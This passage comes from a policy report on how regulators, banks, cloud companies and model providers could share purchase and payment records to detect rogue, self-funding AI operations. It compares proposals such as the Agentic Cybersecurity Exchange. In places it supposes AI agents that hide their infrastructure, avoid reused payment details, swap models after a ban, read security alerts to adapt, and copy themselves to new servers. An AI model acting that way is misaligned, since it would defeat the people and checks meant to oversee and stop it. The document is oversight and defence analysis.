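Most of these permissions depend on a suspected crime, and American criminal statutes apply to people and companies, so software acting alone can't, strictly speaking, commit fraud or launder money. Whether this would block an investigation depends on how the operation got its payment card.

If an AI stole the card, there is a victim and an apparent fraud. Investigators don't need to know who committed a crime before they investigate it, so they can use every channel above. They might discover only at the end that no person was responsible. Little would change if the card came from an account that the AI had opened under a false identity, because the bank could act on what looked like identity fraud. But as the companies gathered more evidence that no human was involved, their claim to be investigating a crime would weaken. In practice, a court would probably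 judge the suspicion by what the companies knew at the time.

The hardest case is one without deception, in which someone sets up a self-funding agent with their own card and real name, then dies or loses the ability to stop it. The agent earns its money lawfully and pays its bills on time. It is a rogue AI operation under the definition used here, but it involves no fraud, laundering or attack on anyone's computers. Investigators could not get a warrant, because a magistrate must find a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The bank could still file a suspicious activity report if the payments looked out of character, and American technology companies could compare customer records. In Europe, a company could try to argue that it had a legitimate interest in asking others about the account.

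The FBI can also demand basic customer details and bank records without a judge's approval when the purpose is to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying. An unexplained AI agent with hidden infrastructure might well look like a foreign intelligence operation at first, which could justify the early requests. That justification would no longer hold once investigators had ruled out a foreign government.

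A company can always act alone. The cloud company's terms of service almost certainly let it suspend an account whose holder won't prove they exist, and a customer identification rule like the one the Commerce Department proposed would strengthen its case for doing so. Suspension would cut the operation off from those eight GPUs, but not from any it rented elsewhere.

The table sorts the main exchanges by whether the law forbids them, allows them for one suspect or simply provides no route.

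| Position | Exchange | Law or missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Barred | A US cloud company volunteers customer records to the police with no emergency or other exception | Stored Communications Act |
| Barred | A US cloud company gives outsiders the files on a customer's machines, with no exception | Stored Communications Act |
| Barred | A US bank tells the customer or the cloud company that it has filed a suspicious activity report | Confidentiality of the reports |
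| Barred, almost certainly | Companies in the EU pool all their customers' records to search for patterns | GDPR |
| Allowed for one suspect | US cloud companies, registrars and model providers compare customer records | No federal ban, even in bulk; protection from lawsuits only for signs of a cyberattack |
| Allowed for one suspect | US banks, card networks and crypto exchanges share information with each other | Section 314(b); suspected laundering, terrorism or, in FinCEN's view, fraud |
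| Allowed for one suspect | US investigators collect records from all four companies | Subpoenas, court orders and warrants; normally a suspected crime |
| Allowed for one suspect | EU banks share information within a partnership | Article 75, from 10 July 2027; higher-risk customers |
| Allowed for one suspect | Any British company informs the National Crime Agency | Crime and Courts Act 2013; must serve the agency's crime-fighting work |
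| No legal channel | A cloud company joins a US or EU bank-sharing scheme | Membership is limited to firms with anti-money-laundering duties |
| No legal channel | A US bank answers a cloud company's questions about an individual who is odd but not suspected of fraud | No exception to bank privacy rules clearly fits |
| No legal channel | US investigators join bank and cloud records on an ownerless AI that has broken no law | No suspected crime, emergency or foreign threat |

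## Who could hold or search the records

Even where the law allows companies and agencies to share what they know about a suspicious account, someone has to request that information and combine it. No organisation now does this for rogue AI. Government bodies can demand records but keep few of them, while companies keep detailed records that mostly cover only their own customers.

### What each candidate holds now

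In the matrix, "part" means that the organisation has some of the records or a limited view of them. Police and intelligence agencies have separate rows because their powers differ.

| Candidate | Payments | Cloud and GPU rental | Model use | Domains and network services | How it could get more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial intelligence units | Part: banks' suspicious activity reports | Only what a bank's report mentions | Only what a bank's report mentions | Only what a bank's report mentions | In the US, searches by banks for named suspects; no equivalent for cloud companies |
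| US Commerce Department | Part: banks' reports on suspected export smuggling | Part: licence records on some foreign users of advanced chips | Part: tests of unreleased models, without customer records | No | Export enforcement; the stalled cloud identity rule |
| Police | Case by case; in Britain, also data on customers flagged by eight banks | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Subpoenas, court orders and warrants |
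| Intelligence agencies | Mostly secret; press reports describe bank and card data | Secret | Secret | Mostly secret; some agencies buy data | Foreign intelligence powers; purchases from brokers |
| AI security institutes | No | No | Part: tests of models, without customer records | No | Agreements with companies |
| Cloud companies | Part: how their own customers pay | Yes, for their own customers | Part, if they also sell models | Part: IP addresses, and domains if they register them | Voluntary sharing |
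| Payment networks and processors | Yes, for payments they carry | Seller and amount; sometimes email and IP address | Seller and amount; sometimes email and IP address | Seller and amount; sometimes email and IP address | Sharing with other financial firms |
| Model providers | Part: how their own customers pay | Only the address of the calling machine | Yes, for their own customers | Only the address of the calling machine | Voluntary sharing |

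A few large companies hold more kinds of records than these rows suggest. Amazon rents out GPUs, sells access to several developers' models and registers domains, so it could compare three kinds of records without requesting data from another company. That might be enough to find an operation that bought all three services from Amazon, but it would not help find one that bought only its servers there.

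The Commerce Department employs AI specialists at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which agreed with several leading developers in May 2026 to examine their models before release, according to EY. Its export-control bureau has investigators who follow up on banks' reports of smuggling. Neither group routinely learns who is renting servers. AI security institutes elsewhere are in a similar position, and Bollinger and colleagues note that the first of these institutes have no binding authority and depend on the companies' cooperation.

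### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

The closest current proposal is the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), which Mittelsteadt and colleagues put forward in their May 2026 report for IAPS. Its only purpose would be to detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Industry would run it, preferably with money from one or more governments, and it would have a duty to protect the public as well as its members.

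The members would be model providers and cloud companies from many countries. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want to include smaller model providers because an attacker could use a weaker model for part of the work. They rejected the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, as a template partly because its membership rules exclude cloud companies. Too many members could damage trust, so they suggest an inner tier of the most important companies, like the one large American financial firms have for their security work.

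They think members may have to share raw data almost immediately, since an agent can split an attack between platforms and finish it quickly. Their example is a programme covering about 70% of the North American electricity market, in which devices on utilities' networks automatically send traffic data to a central team of analysts. ACE could put similar sensors where customers' requests reach a member's models, and look for unusual ways of chaining tools together or dividing work between agents. Cloud companies would also report signs of malicious models running on rented machines and of abnormal computing patterns. A less intrusive version would use decoy servers to attract attacking agents, so analysts could study them without reading ordinary customers' traffic.

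ACE would collect these signals, warn the affected organisations and coordinate members' action against an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say little about coordinating action because their report is about detection, but they note that cloud companies could shut down the machines.

ACE's proposed membership does not include banks, card networks or payment processors, and its list of signals does not include payments. The financial industry's own threat-sharing centre, which has members in more than seventy countries, would remain outside ACE but could send it warning signs, so information from a bank might still reach ACE indirectly.

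This seems a significant omission, because Mittelsteadt and colleagues identify linking activity across platforms as one of ACE's main unsolved problems. Two platforms have few ways of finding out that the same agent is using both. The report proposes digital identifiers for agents and research into behavioural fingerprints. A reused card or wallet could reveal the same link without new technology, although a careful operation would not reuse one.

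ACE's narrow purpose is a larger obstacle. Its remit would cover a rogue operation that broke into servers, but not one that rented them and attacked nobody. The report says ACE might grow, but only into a wider centre for AI cybersecurity.

Nobody appears to have set up ACE by early December 2026. Mittelsteadt and colleagues had asked Congress to commission a detailed plan, and governments to test the sensors with a few companies. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports the closest development: President Trump included an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in an executive order in June. Judging by its name, it will probably deal with attacks and software flaws rather than purchases.

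### The fraud exchange it copies

ACE is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, a non-profit clearing house for information about scams. Google and two other organisations announced it in 2024, and it opened in January 2025, owned by Oxford Information Labs, a British research organisation. Members contribute *signals*, such as web addresses, domains, IP addresses and email addresses that they connect with fraud. Other members can search these signals or feed them into their own systems. SecurityBrief US put the total at 1.2 billion signals in 2026. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that about 60% of shared signals were new to the organisations that received them.

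In the best example of what this adds, Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google's staff used to find a network of Gmail accounts run by criminals in West Africa. Mobile Europe's *UK's Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers' backing* reports that this led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts, about 550 for each address shared, and the discovery of more than 5,000 fake websites.

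Google found the additional accounts in its own records, using starting details from the exchange. The case is therefore a successful query on suspicion, and it shows how much a company with a lot of data can find from one good lead. It provides less evidence about finding offenders whom nobody suspects.

Payment companies have begun to take part. When Mobile Europe covered the case, the exchange was still discussing membership with large banks and payment brands. By July 2026, Visa had noticed unusual payments and domains connected with the football World Cup and had told Meta about them through the exchange. Meta then removed a network of fake Facebook pages promoting fraudulent World Cup websites, according to Salivio in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early* (2026). This is the closest existing example of a technology company using a payment company's suspicions to find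 the same offender. Nothing in the account suggests that Visa gave Meta its customers' payment histories.

The exchange also emphasizes that it held all 12 fake FIFA domains that the FBI later named in a warning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exchange searched for suspicious names using seven keyword patterns, which could also match innocent domains. The number of innocent matches matters as much as the 12 correct ones, and Salivio doesn't give it.

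Other published results also count removals, not mistakes. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Meta removed more than 30,000 entries from Facebook and Instagram based solely on signals from GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency. If 1% of those removals were wrong, Meta wrongly took down more than 300 pages or accounts because of another organisation's error. Members can report false positives to the source, according to a presentation by the Global Signal Exchange (2025), but this helps only if somebody discovers the mistake.

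Scam victims also complain, and volunteers who waste scammers' time send in screenshots, from which the exchange extracts phone numbers and crypto wallet details. A quiet rogue operation would produce almost none of this evidence.

### A monitoring body that starts from public information

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body dedicated to detecting loss of control. Governments, AI security institutes, universities, charities and individual analysts would contribute. One person might follow GPU purchases in company filings while another watched developer forums for reports of strange agents. Bollinger and colleagues compare this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses public information alongside its inspections of nuclear sites.

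The body would have no power to demand records. Bollinger and colleagues consider public sources the practical starting point, because outsiders can use them without permission from AI companies or intelligence services. They suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years, mostly from philanthropists independent of the AI companies, with a limit on the share any one funder may provide.

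Public sources would reveal very little about purchases. Domain registrations and crypto transfers are partly visible, but cloud logs and bills are not, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that the most serious cases would probably leave their traces in these private records. They call for rules that give oversight bodies access to billing records, cloud companies' logs and data on model use. Such rules might require companies to report certain incidents or let a trusted auditor inspect their records. AI security institutes could act as go-betweens, since companies already work with them.

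The study is not entirely consistent about how to get this access. Its governance chapter describes voluntary sharing as unlikely and regulation as the only realistic long-term solution. Its recommendations to policymakers, however, describe compulsory disclosure as unlikely in the current political climate and favour voluntary sharing with incentives, modelled on the groups through which banks exchange signs of fraud. The two positions are compatible if voluntary sharing comes first and regulation later. But cloud companies have little reason of their own to report a paying customer, so the incentives would have to come from elsewhere.

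As a cheaper first step, the study suggests checking whether Britain could use the connection records that internet companies must already keep for a year. Analysts would look at anonymous totals of traffic to AI services, which could show whether the traffic contains a useful signal but could not identify an account.

### Proposals in Washington

None of the main American proposals for regulating frontier AI appears to give any body access to purchase or payment records. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

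The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Both bills cover what developers build, so they would have little effect on an operation running a model that anyone can already download.

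The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes a little closer because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see how a company monitors its customers, and perhaps some of the logs. But their job would be to assess the company's models, and they would not see records from the banks, domain registrars or independent GPU sellers that an operation might use.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could usefully check whether a company would notice an account with no person behind it, but the published commitments do not involve combining customer records. The six companies include no banks or payment companies, and they do not include Amazon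 or Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies.

The June executive order would not provide access either. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and Newsday (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part. If Congress does create a regulator in the Commerce Department, it would have to decide separately whether to give that regulator powers over cloud records.

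### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to organise a search. The ratings are judgements based on the laws and cases already described, since nobody has built any of these systems to look for rogue AI.

| Design | Speed | Coverage | Legal feasibility | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central database | Seconds, once built | Widest, if every seller and bank contributes | Very low; almost certainly unlawful in the EU | Very high: everyone's purchases in one place |
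| Hub that sends queries on suspicion | Hours to weeks | Wide, but only after a first sign of trouble | Fairly good when there is a suspected crime | Moderate: vague suspicions, and searches that spread through shared details |
| Exchange run by industry | Minutes to days | Whatever members already find suspicious | Good for signs of an attack, poor for a customer who is merely odd | Moderate: one member's mistake can spread to all |
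| Matching inside a payment company | Almost immediate | Every purchase it processes, but few details of what the customer bought | Good inside the company, poor for telling sellers | Moderate to high: one company could cut a customer off from many sellers |

The database would be the fastest option only after years of legislation and building, and almost all the extra customers it covered would be innocent. The Global Signal Exchange also keeps its data in one searchable place, but somebody has already linked each of its billion entries to fraud. The privacy objection is much stronger against a store of everyone's purchases than against a shared list of suspicious addresses.

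A hub would save time because an investigator often doesn't know whom to ask next. Suppose a cloud company reports a strange account. The investigator asks the cloud company for the card number, then asks the bank where else the customer has used the card, and then asks the registrar and model provider that the bank identifies. If each reply takes ten days, the three rounds take thirty. A hub that sent the account's email address, card number and IP addresses to all its members at once could have most of the answers in ten. But every member would learn whom the investigator suspected, unless the hub used cryptographic matching.

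FinCEN already runs a similar hub for American banks, which have two weeks to respond, but it would need a new law to include cloud companies, domain registrars and model providers. An official hub would also need someone to judge whether a suspicion was strong enough to justify a search. Without that check, an agency could submit thousands of names and use the hub for bulk searches.

An industry exchange is easier to start. Meta's Raúl Burgos told Salivio that a data-sharing agreement between two organisations normally takes two years. For twenty companies to all share with one another, they would need 190 such agreements, but only twenty memberships in an exchange. Burgos was speaking in support of an exchange that Meta belongs to, so his estimate of two years may be too high, but 190 agreements would be a problem even if each took a month.

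Payment companies already do some of the matching. Visa has a team that looks for organised scams across its network, including cases where each payment seems legitimate. Capezza, Visa's chief risk officer for Europe, wrote in *Visa announces latest milestone for pioneering Scam Disruption Unit* (2026) that the team had identified more than €2.2 billion in attempted fraud in just over two years. Visa's *Every Scammer Leaves a Trail* describes an illustrative case from Mexico in which banks reported suspicious payments to an apparently legitimate travel platform. Visa compared its transaction data with public information and found that several small businesses were using the platform as cover.

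That is encouraging for the problem of resellers, who can hide many customers behind one account. But the team was investigating businesses that take payments, whereas a rogue operation would mostly make them, and even in this case the first lead came from the banks. Visa is also buying BioCatch, whose software looks for fraud in how customers behave on a bank's website or app. Three of the four largest American banks already use it, according to *What Visa's $2.4B BioCatch deal means for your bank* (Pape, 2026). It might help a bank recognise that software is operating an account, but software will also operate many lawful accounts as more people let agents pay for things.

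A processor such as Stripe often holds more join keys than a card network, but its coverage depends on how many of the relevant sellers use it. As an invented example, suppose an operation buys from four sellers and the processor serves half of all sellers. If the operation chooses sellers without regard to who handles the payment, the processor has a 69% chance of seeing at least two of the purchases, the minimum needed to link any. If the processor serves a quarter of sellers, the chance falls to 26%. An operation that paid every seller in stablecoins from its own wallet could avoid the processor completely.

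Of the four designs, the hub seems easiest to justify to the public, but it needs a lead to start from. A payment company or an industry exchange might supply one, so these designs would work better together.

### Purchases in several countries

A rogue operation could easily rent servers in one country, register domains in another and pay through a third. SecurityBrief US reports a study in which 91% of anti-fraud leaders called cross-border data sharing essential, although most data-sharing platforms still focus on one country.

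Card networks have an advantage because they already process payments between countries. When someone with a card issued in Germany pays an American cloud company, the network records the payment without anyone having to send a request abroad. Financial intelligence units can exchange reports through an association called the Egmont Group, but those reports originate with banks and would contain few details about servers.

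Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider three ways for ACE to work internationally. A single global body would produce the best analysis, but some countries' laws might prevent companies from sending it data. Separate national bodies would fit those laws better but might miss an operation spread across several countries. The compromise is a network in which regional centres hold the data and a central team coordinates the analysis. This network looks the most practical option for purchase records, since a European centre could answer a question about one account without sending customers' files to the United States.

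Even a good network would miss some sellers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues see the United States as the natural sponsor for ACE, but Chinese cloud companies seem unlikely to send data to an exchange funded by the US government. A small GPU seller that accepts crypto without asking for a name might not join any exchange. If most large sellers took part, an operation looking for privacy would have a reason to buy from those that did not. That could still help investigators, who would have fewer sellers to examine.

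### Who would act on a hit

In the Global Signal Exchange, each member decides for itself what to do about a signal. Google disabled the accounts in the West African case and made a criminal referral to the National Crime Agency, which is working with police in the region. Stopping a rogue AI would probably also take several organisations, because only the cloud company can switch off the AI's machines, only the model provider can close its account and only the bank can block its card.

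Poor coordination could make things worse. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers can replace one model with another, so a ban by one provider achieves little if the rest don't know about it. They add that agents may read published security alerts and change their methods. If the model provider acted first, an operation that had already paid a week's server rent could switch to a downloaded model and start copying itself to other servers.

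Waiting to shut down an operation until investigators have found every account is also risky. An agent that is breaking into computers should lose access to its machines at once, even if some of its other accounts stay hidden as a result. If an operation is paying for its servers and shows no sign of an attack, a delay of a few days to preserve records and trace its accounts would probably be worthwhile.

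It is much less clear who would make that choice. Police could lead if they suspected a crime. Bollinger and colleagues don't give their monitoring body the job of responding to confirmed cases, because they think that needs a different kind of organisation. AI security institutes could help establish whether a person was in control, but they can't order a company to do anything. If the operation had broken no law, the cloud company would in practice decide under its own terms of service.

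If members acted simultaneously, mistakes would also do more damage. A start-up wrongly flagged on a shared list could lose its servers, model access and bank card on the same day, and each company might tell it to complain to another. Members could reduce this risk by checking their own records before acting, as the EU will require banks that share suspicions to do. The organisation that first flagged a customer should also have to answer that customer's appeal and tell every other member if the flag was wrong.
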